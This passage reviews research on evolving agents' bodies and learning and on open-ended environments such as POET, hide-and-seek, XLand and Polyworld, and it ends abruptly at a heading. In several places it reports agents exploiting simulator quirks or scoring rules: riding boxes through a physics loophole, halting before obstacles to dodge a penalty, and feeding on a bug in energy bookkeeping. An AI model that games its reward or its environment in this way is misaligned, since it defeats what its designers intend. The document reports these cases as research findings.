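Each run began with 576 random bodies. The program gave each body a neural network with about 250,000 random weights and trained the network by reinforcement learning over 5 million steps of simulated experience. A body's fitness was its average reward near the end of training. The program then repeatedly drew four bodies at random and made a mutated copy of the fittest. The copy learned from scratch with a new random network, then replaced the oldest body in the population.

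Selection was fairly weak because the simulation removed the oldest body rather than the worst one. A mediocre body had several chances to produce a better descendant before it was removed, and 15 to 20 of the original lineages typically survived to the end of a run. A run covered about ten generations and 4,000 bodies, with 20 billion steps of experience in total, and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

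### Plains, rubble and a box

Gupta and colleagues did three runs in each of three environments. On flat terrain, fitness depended only on forward movement. On variable terrain, the goal was the same, but the ground had hills, steps and rubble in a new random order each time. In the hardest environment, the animal had to push a small box to a target across this kind of varied ground, with the box and target in new places each time.

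Average fitness roughly tripled on flat and variable terrain and doubled in the box environment. Some bodies from flat terrain moved by falling forwards and catching themselves on a single limb attached to the head. On variable terrain, evolution often replaced this limb with a symmetrical pair, which was steadier. Bodies from the box environment had arms that reached forward like pincers to guide the box.

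The experimenters still had to end an attempt whenever an animal's head dropped below half its original height, because otherwise almost every animal fell over immediately and wriggled along like a snake.

The main test used eight tasks that had played no part in selection:

- running back and forth between two points;
- reaching random points;
- getting through a field of obstacles;
- exploring as much ground as possible;
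- escaping from a hilly bowl;
- climbing a slope;
- pushing a box up a slope;
- moving a ball to a target.

Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained each from scratch on every task five times, with a different random start each time. All the bodies used the same kind of network and the same learning method, so any consistent difference had to come from the bodies.

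Bodies from the box environment did better than those from flat terrain on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from variable terrain beat those from flat terrain on five of the six tasks without an object to move, and did about equally well on the two tasks with one. When Gupta and colleagues cut the learning period from 5 million steps to 1 million, both groups beat the flat-terrain bodies on all eight tasks, and by larger margins.

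Some test tasks resembled the harder environments, but that can explain at most part of the variable-terrain bodies' advantage. Pushing a box up a slope is close to pushing one across rough ground, and several tasks require an animal to head for a particular place, which only the box environment had required during evolution. But three of the six tasks without an object took place on flat, open ground. The variable-terrain bodies won five of the six, so they must have won at least two of those three, even though evolution had rewarded them only for going forward.

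The experiment doesn't show whether the difficulty or the variety of the harder environments mattered, because each environment added new demands to the previous one and so increased both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that animals in the harder environments had more to learn in the same 5 million steps, which strengthened selection for bodies that were easy to control. Separating the effects of difficulty and variety would require, for example, an environment with a single very difficult kind of ground.

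### Learning in half the time

Learning also became faster over the generations. Gupta and colleagues chose a performance level that a quarter of the first 576 bodies had exceeded, and measured how long later bodies needed to reach it. Within ten generations, the average time fell by half. In one lineage chosen as an illustration, the eighth-generation body reached its first-generation ancestor's final performance in a fifth of the time and ended up performing twice as well.

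They call this a morphological Baldwin effect, meaning one that acts through the shape of the body. Skills that ancestors learned late in life appeared early in the lives of their descendants. This is a stronger version than Baldwin's because fitness depended only on performance at the end of the learning period, so early failures did not lower a slow learner's fitness.

Part of the effect may come from how it was measured. Suppose an animal's performance after learning for time t is F(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where F is the limit it approaches and τ sets how quickly it approaches that limit. With F = 100, the animal reaches 75 after 1.39τ. If evolution doubles F and leaves τ unchanged, the animal reaches 75 after only 0.47τ, about a third of the time. A body with a higher limit will therefore pass a fixed level sooner, even if it approaches its limit no faster.

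Gupta and colleagues looked for a physical cause of the faster learning and found two properties that improved along with it. More of the later bodies could stand without any control, and later bodies used less energy per unit of mass to achieve the same reward. Selection didn't reward either property directly. But in every generation, the more efficient bodies tended both to learn faster and to perform better in the end, so selection for final performance could also produce faster learning. These are correlations, though it is plausible that an animal learns faster when it doesn't have to learn to stay upright.

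*Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) reports a similar trend. It compared each robot's speed before and after the robot learned to walk. The average gain from learning grew steadily over 30 generations, as the population shifted towards large bodies with a few long limbs.

### Only the body was inherited

In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, a child inherited its parent's body but none of its network. This helps test generality, because evolution could not store a finished way of walking in the genome. Every animal had to learn, and the held-out tasks measured how well it learned.

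But evolution could not improve the learner either. Chalmers's genomes specified how a network changed its weights, whereas here people chose the learning method, the network's layout and the length of the learning period, and all three stayed fixed throughout. Memory, planning and better ways of exploring could not evolve. The harder environments selected for a body that simplified the problem, and such a body may even reduce the need for a clever brain.

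The test was also limited to eight tasks that involved moving around or pushing something, and the simulation gave each animal the location of the relevant object, so it never had to recognise or search for one. The result is good evidence that a harder environment can produce bodies that make new movements easier to learn. Testing whether it would also produce better brains requires experiments in which the network itself evolves.

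### Starting points for learning

Midler and Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the initial weights of neural networks that had no bodies. Each network learned by gradient descent, and its performance after training determined whether it reproduced. Its offspring inherited its initial weights with small random changes.

In one task, the networks had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Each generation learned by making 100 passes through the data. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task at birth than the first generation had been. But when Midler and Vazquez let the evolved networks learn for longer, they reached more than 99% accuracy after 148 passes, while networks with random starting weights needed 1,597.

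In Hinton and Nowlan's model, the answer gradually became inborn, but here evolution produced a readiness to learn it. The scoring allowed this because a network lost no points for lacking the answer at birth.

The other task was to balance a pole, and the method failed at it. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks kept the pole up for an average of 5 steps out of a possible 1,000, about the same as untrained networks. Gradient descent alone and evolution alone both reached 1,000. The failed networks' choices between left and right matched those of the successful networks more often than chance would predict, so they weren't random. Midler and Vazquez see this as a sign of hidden learning, but they didn't test whether evolution had made later learning faster on this task, only on the one with plants and animals.

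The journal eLife published Midler and Vazquez's paper with its reviews in August 2026 and rated the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a control without selection, in which a network alternates between a little training and a little random noise. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the speed-up is due to selection. The other reviewer noted that researchers had already combined evolved starting weights with gradient descent, and that the outcome probably depends heavily on how much learning each generation gets. This reviewer also suspected that evolution had merely pushed the network's internal responses to different items far apart, which would make almost any later labelling of those items easier to learn.

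The most important gap for the question of generality is that the networks evolved and learned on the same task. Their faster start could be a highly specialised adaptation to facts that thousands of their ancestors had also faced. One reviewer proposed evolving the networks on a group of tasks and then testing how quickly they learn a particular one.

Evolving such a head start also takes a lot of computation. With 100 networks per generation, 4,000 generations take 40 million passes through the data, and each later learner saves about 1,450 passes. About 27,000 learners would have to use the evolved weights to save as many passes as evolution took.

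### Do changing seasons favour larger networks?

In biology, the cognitive buffer hypothesis is that large brains evolved because they help animals survive in changing conditions. The expensive brain hypothesis is that a larger brain uses more energy, so it can evolve only if an animal takes in more energy or saves it elsewhere. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, compared these ideas in a simulation where the size of the neural network could evolve.

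The agents lived for 100 steps on a 20 × 20 grid with ten edible and ten poisonous items, which they could tell apart by colour. A life had between one and four seasons, each with its own colours for food and poison. NEAT evolved the wiring, the starting weights and the settings of the learning method. Each network learned for 1,000 practice lives before its fitness was measured, and its offspring did not inherit what it had learned. Every condition had 20 runs, each with 150 agents and 400 generations.

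In half of the conditions, every agent lost the same small amount of energy per step. In the others, the loss rose in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. An agent with a network of the original size lost one unit over its life, the energy in one food item, and an agent with a network twice as large lost two.

When larger networks carried no extra penalty, networks grew in all four environments, and their final size did not differ significantly with the number of seasons. When size was penalized, networks tended to be smaller in more changeable environments, meaning those with more seasons. Networks from the four-season world were significantly smaller than those from the one- and two-season worlds, while three-season networks did not differ significantly from any of the others.

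Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that their results support the expensive brain hypothesis. Agents in worlds with more seasons collected less food, and a statistical analysis linked the smaller networks to this lower intake. But the agents could not starve, because running low on energy neither shortened their lives nor ended a trial. The program only subtracted a penalty for the network from each agent's score and let the top 10% reproduce. Under this rule, a poor food supply doesn't by itself select against large networks, since lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Selection favors an additional connection only if it adds more to the score through food than it adds to the penalty, and in the four-season world additional connections apparently did so less often.

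Much of the growth seems to have been useless. In all four environments, the smaller networks that evolved with an energy penalty collected about as much food, net of poison, as the larger ones that evolved without one. Heesom-Green and colleagues also measured how well the wiring balanced separate modules with communication between them. This balance changed with size in much the same way in networks that evolved with randomly assigned fitness, so the more elaborate wiring was probably a by-product of growth.

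The changing seasons may also have required less intelligence than they seem to. They always came in the same order, and each colour was either food or poison throughout a run, so an agent in the four-season world could do well with a fixed list of four colours to eat and four to avoid. The networks had no recurrent connections, so they couldn't have used earlier experience to keep track of the season. In a fairer test of the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the same colour would be food in one season and poison in another, the seasons would come in an unpredictable order, and the networks would have a memory. Heesom-Green and colleagues are already testing recurrent networks.

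## POET, hide-and-seek and XLand: environments that become harder as agents improve

The seasons in Heesom-Green and colleagues' simulation kept the same order and colours for 400 generations. An agent that already ate the right colours had little left to gain, as eventually happens in any environment that never changes. Selection depends on differences in fitness, which shrink once most individuals can do the task. These differences are also small at the start if the task is so hard that almost everyone fails. If each individual either succeeds or fails, and a share p of the population succeeds, the variance in fitness is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half succeed but only about 0.01 when 99% succeed or 99% fail.

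An environment can keep selecting for new abilities if it gets harder about as fast as the population improves. Experimenters could plan a series of increasingly hard tasks, but Lehman and Stanley objected that they would have to guess the right intermediate steps. Three research groups automated the series instead. Uber's program evolved obstacle courses together with the walkers that had to cross them. OpenAI had two teams compete, so that each team's progress made the other's task harder. DeepMind generated hundreds of thousands of games and trained its agents on those of suitable difficulty.

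### Courses that evolve with their walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), describes Uber's program. The walker was the two-legged robot from BipedalWalkerHardcore, and its genome had 2,804 numbers, as calculated earlier.

Each obstacle course also had a genome, which specified the ranges of stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. It included a random seed so that the program could rebuild exactly the same course.

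A run began with one flat course and one random network. The program then repeatedly created new courses, improved the walkers and moved walkers between courses.

A course could have offspring only if its walker scored at least 200, which usually meant that the walker could reach the far end. The program produced 512 mutated candidates at a time, changing the height of the stumps by 0.2, for example, or the width of the gaps by 0.4. It then tested a walker on each candidate and rejected courses that were too hard (a score below 50) or too easy (above 300). It gave priority to the remaining candidates that were least like the courses it already had. It kept a limited number of courses active, 20 in the main runs, and retired the oldest when there were too many.

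Meanwhile, every walker practised on its own course. In each round, the program improved the walker by one step of evolution strategies, based on 512 altered copies of it.

At intervals, the program also tested every walker on all the other courses, both as it was and after one step of training there. If a walker from another course did better than the course's current walker, a copy of the better walker replaced the current one. Each run made about 19,000 of these checks, and about half led to a replacement.

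In one case, transfer to a harder course and back helped a walker escape a local optimum. The walker on the first, flat course moved in a crouch. After 400 rounds, the program created a variant of this course with small stumps, and a copy of the crouching walker kept stumbling over them. Over several hundred rounds, the copy learned to stand up and jump. In round 1,175, the program copied it back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching walker and eventually scored 349. When Wang and colleagues let the crouching walker practise on flat ground for 3,000 rounds without transfers, it reached only 309.

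### What direct optimisation could not solve

Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and ran evolution strategies directly on each one, starting from random networks. A course counted as solved if the walker reached the end and scored at least 230. The best score in five runs on each course was 39.6 on rugged ground, 24.0 on steep stairs, 19.2 on a mixed course, 17.9 on wide gaps and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of a dangerous obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and none for standing still. One put a foot into the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out.

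POET used the same optimiser and the same kind of network, so its success must have come from the succession of courses and the transfers. That supports the view that tasks, as well as search methods, have limited evolved networks.

In another comparison, a walker began on flat ground and met gradually larger obstacles until it reached a chosen target course. The walker got as many optimisation steps as POET had spent on that course and its ancestors. This method often solved the easiest group of targets, but it fell well short on the hardest. In that group, the maximum stump height was at least 2.4 units, the maximum gap width at least 6 units and the roughness at least 4.5, compared with 2, 3 and 1 in the standard version of the task. When the researchers ran POET without transfers, it solved no courses in the hardest group either.

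These comparisons favour POET in one way, because all the targets were courses it had already solved. Direct optimisation may be able to solve equally hard courses that POET would never reach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. The budget for the gradual method also left out POET's work on other branches, even though nobody could have known beforehand which branches would supply useful walkers.

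### Enhanced POET

POET's courses could vary only within limits people had set. For instance, once gaps had appeared, 23 upward mutations were enough to bring them to their maximum width. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacles with a small network of the kind that drew pictures on Picbreeder. The network took a horizontal position and returned the height of the ground there. NEAT could keep adding neurons to the network, so the ground could become more and more irregular.

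The original program measured the difference between two courses by comparing their stumps, gaps and roughness, but these landscapes had no such list of features. Wang and colleagues therefore compared courses by how the walkers ranked on each one. The program tested all current and past walkers on a course, ignored differences among very low or very high scores, and spaced the ranks evenly between −0.5 and 0.5.

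With five walkers, the ranks are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If two courses put the walkers in the same order, the distance between the courses is zero. If one course reverses the other's order, the distance is √(1² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1.58. A walker that holds one leg in the air might come last on flat ground and first among high stumps, so adding stumps would count as a real change. Adding bumps that affected all walkers equally would not count, because the order would stay the same.

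The new measure could be used in almost any simulated world, but on the original type of course, POET needed about 82% more computation to reach the same variety and difficulty as with the hand-made measure. The researchers saved some of this computation by making transfers stricter. A visitor now had to beat the resident's best score from its last five tests, both before and after a step of practice. The share of successful replacements fell from 50% to 22%, apparently because many of the earlier ones had been due to luck. With the stricter rule, the program needed only about 80% as much computation as before to produce equally difficult courses.

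To see whether a run was still producing anything new, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any earlier walker and that the program later solved. This count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds in the original POET, but was still rising after 60,000 rounds in Enhanced POET, a run that took 12 days on 750 processor cores. Growth slowed somewhat after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to solve. Again, neither evolution strategies nor a standard reinforcement learning method could solve the late courses directly with the same amount of computation.

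Wang and colleagues tested the walkers across the first 80 courses of a run and found that they tended to be specialists. The population could cross a great variety of ground, but each network was suited to only part of it. POET gives a course to whichever walker does best there, which doesn't reward a walker for doing well on many courses. In the 2019 paper, the researchers suggested rewarding breadth directly by scoring a walker on several courses at once.

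### Hide-and-seek

In POET, a course stayed the same while a walker practised on it, whereas an opponent can change continuously. Sims's creatures had competed for a cube in 1994, and OpenAI used competition between agents on a far larger scale in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019).

One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. If all the hiders were out of sight, each hider received 1 point per time step and each seeker lost 1. If a seeker could see any hider, each seeker received 1 point and each hider lost 1. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. The only other score was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents received no points for touching a box or a ramp.

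The strategies changed in six phases:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders moved boxes together, or against walls, and locked them to make a shelter.
3. About 75 million games later, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelter.
4. After another 10 million games, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
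6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter.

The researchers had expected the fourth phase to be the last. The agents could ride a box only because the simulation let them push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. Like Sims's falling creatures, they had exploited a quirk of the simulated world.

OpenAI trained these agents by reinforcement learning, not evolution. The agents all shared one network, and gradient descent adjusted its 1.6 million weights. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of a changing environment, but it does not show whether evolution would have found the same strategies.

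In the standard setup, the agents also needed 132 million games, or almost 32 billion time steps, to reach the fourth phase, which took 34 hours of computing. With much smaller batches of experience per update, they never reached it. When Baker and colleagues randomised the space less, fewer phases appeared, and hiders sometimes just ran away behind a box.

To test whether the agents had learned anything more widely useful, the researchers trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, sensors and actions. They compared these agents with some that started from random weights and others that had been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

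| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Find the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the group rewarded for unfamiliar situations |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final result as random weights, but slightly slower learning |

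The most revealing result is that the agents had no head start in building a shelter around something else, even after hundreds of millions of games in which they had built shelters to hide in. Baker and colleagues think the agents could reuse some of their ways of representing the world but not the building skill itself. They suspect that the network's skills were entangled, much as Kumar and colleagues later described in networks that drew pictures. Six rounds of increasingly clever strategy had produced only modest general ability. Baker and colleagues doubt that this version of the game would lead to a seventh round.

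### XLand

DeepMind's XLand varied the agents' goals as well as their opponents. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) put agents in simulated three-dimensional worlds with ramps, platforms and objects in four shapes and three colours. Each player had a goal built from simple relations, such as "hold the yellow cube" or "be near the black sphere and out of the opponent's sight". A game assigned a goal to every player, and a task consisted of a game, a world and a set of other players.

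These parts can be combined in many ways. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. About 200 simple relations, arranged into goals of up to three alternatives with three conditions each, allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

Most random tasks would be useless for training because they are too easy or too hard, so the program tested each proposed task in ten trial games, each scored from 0 to 900. Under one example set of thresholds from Stooke and colleagues, the agent trained on a task only if it beat a randomly acting player by at least 2 points in every trial and never scored more than 450. An agent that scored about 100 in all ten trials would train on the task. A score of 0 in any trial meant the task was still too hard, and a score of 600 meant it was too easy.

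Reinforcement learning set the agents' weights, while evolution adjusted how they learned and which tasks they met. Several agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds for accepting tasks. From time to time, the program compared them on a separate set of tasks. If one agent was at least as good as another at every level of performance compared, and better at some, a copy of it replaced the weaker agent. The copy kept the stronger agent's network but had slightly altered thresholds and learning settings.

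Training went through five such populations in succession. Each new population began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and its opponents included the best earlier agents. The final agent had trained on about 700,000 different games.

Stooke and colleagues then tested the agent on 11,746 held-out tasks, which combined 1,678 pairs of game and world with seven kinds of other player. They had excluded games and worlds too similar to these from training. The agent earned some reward on 95% of the tasks, including every one that a person could solve. Nearly all the rest were impossible, for example because the agent had to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object.

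That is an impressive range, but "something" could mean a single moment of success in a game of 900 time steps. The median score was 112% of a reference level set by agents DeepMind had trained earlier, not by people. A better guide is a set of 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which had not appeared in training. The final agent averaged 585 points out of 900 on these tasks, at least 65% of the best possible result.

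The agent also missed a winning strategy in one task, where each player could hold a yellow, purple or black sphere. Purple beat yellow, black beat purple and yellow beat black. The opponent always went for yellow, but the agent never deliberately picked up purple, though it often stole the yellow sphere instead. In another task, the agent had to put three cubes in the right order, and it moved them around for about 50 seconds before getting it right. Stooke and colleagues describe this as experimentation. The agent may have been testing possibilities, or it may have moved the cubes about until they happened to be in the right order, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

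XLand's enormous supply of tasks did little good without a filter that matched them to the agent's current ability. Stooke and colleagues tested what the parts of the method contributed. Removing selection among agents lowered performance by about 20%, and also replacing a network component designed for XLand's goals lowered it by about another 30%. Removing only the task filter lowered it by about 65%. At the start of training, agents without the filter and a special reward for exploring learned nothing useful.

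XLand's agent was given its goal from the start and usually had one attempt, so the results mostly concern performance on held-out tasks. Its successor, AdA, came closer to the test of learning within a lifetime. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with human players over repeated trials on 30 held-out, hand-designed tasks. The median score rose with more trials for both, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the humans, especially over the first few trials.

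AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of its test tasks. That is much stronger evidence of learning than the walkers or the hide-and-seek agents provide. Still, the median can rise even if an agent makes no progress on some tasks, and the test doesn't measure performance on problems outside this kind of world.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, a senior researcher on POET, made such environments part of a larger plan. Most AI research follows what Clune calls the manual approach in *AI-GAs* (2019), in which people discover the components of intelligence and try to combine them. He instead proposed an AI-generating algorithm, a program that would itself learn how to produce general AI.

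The plan has three "pillars": searching for network architectures, as NEAT does on a small scale; learning the learning algorithm, as evolution did in Chalmers's and Miconi's experiments; and generating the environments in which learning takes place, as POET does.

Clune's main argument is that a simple evolutionary process has already produced human intelligence. He thinks the approach might produce general AI sooner than manual design would, though he accepts that it could be slower. Even then, he considers the work worthwhile because it would show under what conditions a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence. He notes that the approach raises its own safety and ethical questions.

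The experiments so far have automated parts of this plan. POET generated environments, but people chose the walkers' network layout and learning method. In XLand, people designed a network component around the structure of the goals, and performance dropped without it. Chalmers's program found a learning rule, but he wrote the tasks.

Combining the pillars would also multiply the computation. The program can judge an architecture only by training it, and a learning algorithm only by using it in several environments. With 100 architectures, 100 learning algorithms and 100 environments, there are a million combinations to train. A clever search would skip most of them, but each remaining combination could take as long as a whole POET or XLand run if the environments were rich enough.

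### Bounded worlds

The most serious objection to these systems is that the generator limits what agents can learn. Wang and colleagues raised a version of this objection to competition alone, arguing that agents that keep competing at a fixed task, such as pushing each other off a pedestal, will not learn to write poetry or do mathematics, however strong their opponents become. They concluded that the environment has to change too, eventually including what it rewards. POET changed the environment but rewarded every walker in the same way.

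XLand varied the goals, but all its games concern the positions of players and objects and who can see them. Even 10³⁷ such games may not include one that rewards planning for next week or understanding a sentence. Goddard and colleagues found a similar distinction between the number of training tasks and how much they differ.

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), the latter one of the XLand researchers, criticize both POET and XLand in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* for producing variations within one family of environments. They argue that the agents reuse a skill when a similar situation comes up, but don't break skills down into smaller operations and recombine them for an unfamiliar kind of problem. They propose training networks to break down and recombine skills in this way, using a small stock of operations and rules for combining them.

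Wang and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They expect even Enhanced POET to run out of new terrain that agents can cross, but they blame the obstacle-course world rather than the algorithm. If they are right, a richer world would keep the process going, but not necessarily lead to intelligence, because a world can become harder in ways that mainly reward stronger legs or better balance.

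### Arms races that go in circles

Another weakness of competition is that it can go in circles, as the game with three spheres shows. Suppose a population always picks yellow. Agents that pick purple beat it and take over, then lose to agents that pick black, which lose to agents that pick yellow. Each new population has beaten the one before, but after three replacements the population picks yellow again.

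An experimenter who looked only at wins against current opponents might mistake this for steady progress. Baker and colleagues recognised that rewards can't show whether both competing teams are improving or neither is. They tracked the phases of hide-and-seek by measuring how the agents moved and locked objects, and used the five new tasks as a further check.

One remedy is to keep training against old opponents. If a third of the opponents pick each colour, an agent that always picks the same one gains nothing on average, so no colour can take over the population. DeepMind's agents trained against the best agents of earlier populations for a similar reason. Stooke and colleagues also took 13 versions of the final agent, saved at different points in training, and had them play each other at hide-and-seek in every pairing. Later versions were mostly better in both roles and showed no sign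 of having forgotten how to deal with earlier ones. This suggests the agents weren't circling in this game, though hide-and-seek may be less prone to circling than the game with spheres.

### Language models as designers

A language model can loosen the limits of a hand-made generator because it can describe tasks in words or write them as code. Much of the existing work uses language models to produce parts of a task or solutions. Momennejad and Raileanu discuss several examples. In Voyager (2023), a language model proposes the next goal for an agent in a game world and writes the agent's skills as code. In Eureka (2023), a language model writes reward functions. AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to rewrite programs, and evolution keeps the better versions.

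These systems accumulate useful programs and skills. But Momennejad and Raileanu point out that how Voyager combines skills depends on its language model's weights. The agent's abilities therefore depend partly on what the model had already learned from human writing. If such a system became generally intelligent, it would show that existing intelligence can design good lessons, but not whether selection could produce general intelligence without that help.

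It is also uncertain how long a language model would keep producing new challenges. In Earle and colleagues' rebuilt Picbreeder, the standard version of Gemini kept returning to the same few forms. That experiment involved pictures, but a model that designs environments could repeat itself in the same way, giving agents many new tasks that require no new abilities.

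## Polyworld: survival as the only test

POET's walkers, OpenAI's hiders and DeepMind's agents all worked for points that somebody had defined, whereas an ecological simulation gives no points. In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994), Larry Yaeger of Apple Computer described a simulated world whose organisms had neural networks for brains and had to find food and mates or die out. He wanted to know whether complex survival strategies would appear without anyone programming them, and to make artificial life as close as possible to real life. He also saw the project as a path towards artificial intelligence that, as in nature, relied on nervous systems evolving in an ecology.

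Yaeger knew of Chalmers's finding that learning rules become more general when they evolve on more tasks. He thought free movement through a simulated world could supply a practically unlimited variety of input. It did vary what the organisms saw that much, but every organism in Polyworld still had the same task, which was to get energy and pass on its genes. The details of the world determined how much intelligence that took.

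### The organisms

Polyworld was a flat plain with pieces of food and sometimes a few walls. At every time step, the program drew the scene from each organism's point of view, as a video game does, and fed one row of the pixels into its network. The pixels were not labelled as food or rivals, but their colours held information that organisms could evolve to use. Food was green, and an organism looked redder the more strongly its network signalled fighting and bluer the more strongly it signalled mating. The network also received the organism's energy level and a random number.

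Seven output neurons controlled eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the field of view and the brightness of a patch on the front of the body. Two organisms in the same place had a child if both signalled mating strongly enough, but either could attack the other on its own. Every action, neuron and connection used energy. In Heesom-Green and colleagues' simulation, such penalties only lowered a score, but in Polyworld an organism that ran out of energy died.

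Each organism had two stores of energy. Eating filled both and activity drained both, but an attack drained only the first. When the first store was empty, the organism died and became food containing the energy left in the second. Killing a well-fed organism therefore yielded a lot of food, which gave organisms a reason to hunt.

The genome specified the body's size, strength and top speed. For the brain, it specified the number of neurons in each of up to five internal groups and how densely each group connected to every other. A brain of up to 185 neurons took 2,146 genes, while an earlier version, which listed every connection among 200 neurons, had needed 40,000. The connection weights were random at birth, as in Chalmers's experiment.

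Experience then changed the weights by a version of the Hebbian rule mentioned earlier:

Δs = η(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5),

where a and b are the activities of the two connected neurons, between 0 and 1, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and activities of 0.9 and 0.8, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012. It rises by the same amount if both neurons are quiet, at 0.1 and 0.2, and falls by 0.012 if one is at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. The formula contains no reward and no correct answer, so a connection could grow stronger whether or not the result was good for the organism. A meal could affect learning only indirectly, through the neuron that sensed energy. The genome set a separate learning rate for each pair of groups, and a rate of zero made a connection fixed, like an instinct.

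### From a score to survival

A population of random networks may die out before selection can improve it, so Yaeger began with an ordinary fitness function. It rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy left. Whenever the population fell below a minimum, the program created another random organism, bred two of the best so far or, rarely, brought back the best one ever. Once the organisms reproduced often enough to maintain their numbers, the program stopped adding new ones and the fitness function no longer had any effect.

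Some populations reached this point without help and others never did. Yaeger counted the latter as failures and described behaviour only from the successes, so his results do not show how often such a world works. He observed that life flourished in energy-rich simulations and languished in energy-starved ones. The experimenter therefore has to provide enough energy for clumsy organisms to survive at first, but that abundance puts little pressure on their descendants to improve.

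### Four ways of life that needed no eyes

The same few types of organism evolved again and again. Yaeger called them species because each had a distinctive way of life, though he did not compare their genes.

| Species | Behaviour | Why it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Frenetic joggers | Ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate | The world had no walls and its edges wrapped around, and food and mates were common enough to run into by chance |
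| Indolent cannibals | Stayed beside their parents and offspring, and mated with, killed and ate one another | Newborns came with energy that their parents did not have to supply |
| Edge runners | Ran round and round the edge of the world | Walls along the edge stopped them from falling off, and mates and dead bodies collected there |
| Dervishes | Turned rapidly all the time | Any organism that crossed the edge died |

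The cannibals were exploiting a mistake in how the simulation tracked energy, much as Sims's first walkers exploited their height. When Yaeger made parents supply a newborn's energy from their own stores, cannibal colonies formed only occasionally and briefly, near the corners of the world. To test whether cannibals stayed together to eat the dead, he stopped the dead from turning into food. Colonies still formed, so the main advantage seems to have been that mates were always close by.

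The dervishes' turning kept them away from the deadly edge but still covered enough ground for them to encounter food and each other. They kept the same basic way of moving as they evolved for hundreds of generations, but their aggressiveness changed, with waves of more and less fighting spreading through neighbouring populations.

Yaeger pointed out that all four ways of life would have worked without sight, even though the organisms had colour vision, brains that could evolve and connections that could learn. A jogger, for example, would have done just as well blind. The cannibals and edge runners even simplified their world, which Yaeger described as reduced almost to a point for the cannibals and to a line for the edge runners. An organism living on a line has little need to look for anything.

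### Grazing, foraging and following

Sight became useful in some worlds. The first visual response that Yaeger noticed was to speed up when something came into view, which could bring an organism to food or a mate sooner. Some organisms ran away when attacked, and others fought back. A few grazed, slowing down whenever they reached food. Grazing was absent from the early simulations and still uncommon in the later ones, even though an organism can do it without eyes by stopping while its energy is rising.

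Yaeger saw more elaborate behaviour in only one simulation, his most recent at the time of writing. Tens or hundreds of its organisms sought out food and circled it as they ate, or followed each other, sometimes in small swarms. He never saw either behaviour in the older brains whose genomes listed every connection, and he credited the newer way of describing the wiring. He may be right, but he was changing the program throughout this period, and one simulation is not enough to separate the effect of the new wiring description from the effects of his other changes.

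The evidence is also informal, because Yaeger identified these behaviours by watching and had not yet analysed the networks that produced them. Swarming may require only a very simple brain, and Yaeger noted that an attraction to anything bright or moving would be enough.

Yaeger thought the organisms were, at best, about as intelligent as the simplest forms of life. He thought that simulating *Aplysia*, a sea slug whose nervous system biologists have studied in detail, would be a considerable achievement, and that rats and monkeys could serve as later milestones.

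### A million of everything

Yaeger asked what might happen with more organisms, bigger brains and longer runs. A large simulation at the time had about 300 organisms with 300 neurons each and ran for about 1,000 generations. Raising all three numbers to a million would take about 3,300 × 3,300 × 1,000, or roughly 10¹⁰, times as much computing power. He pointed out that this would be about enough to simulate a human brain, with one fast computer of the day for every neuron, but that nobody knew how to construct such a brain. He suggested that the same machines could instead evolve the equivalent of several new species of laboratory rat every week.

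The arithmetic holds only if the number of connections per neuron stays constant as brains grow. If each neuron could connect to all the others, 3,300 times as many neurons would mean about 11 million times as many connections, and the total factor would be closer to 4 × 10¹³. Computers are far more powerful than they were in 1994, and researchers have run ecologies of tens of thousands of agents.

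A more serious difficulty is that evolution favors a larger brain only if it helps the organism survive. In the joggers' world, a million organisms with a million neurons each could still live well by running straight ahead, and under Polyworld's rules their unused neurons would consume energy. To get rats, Yaeger would have needed a world in which only something like a rat could survive, and his calculation does not include the work of designing that world.

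### A measure of neural complexity

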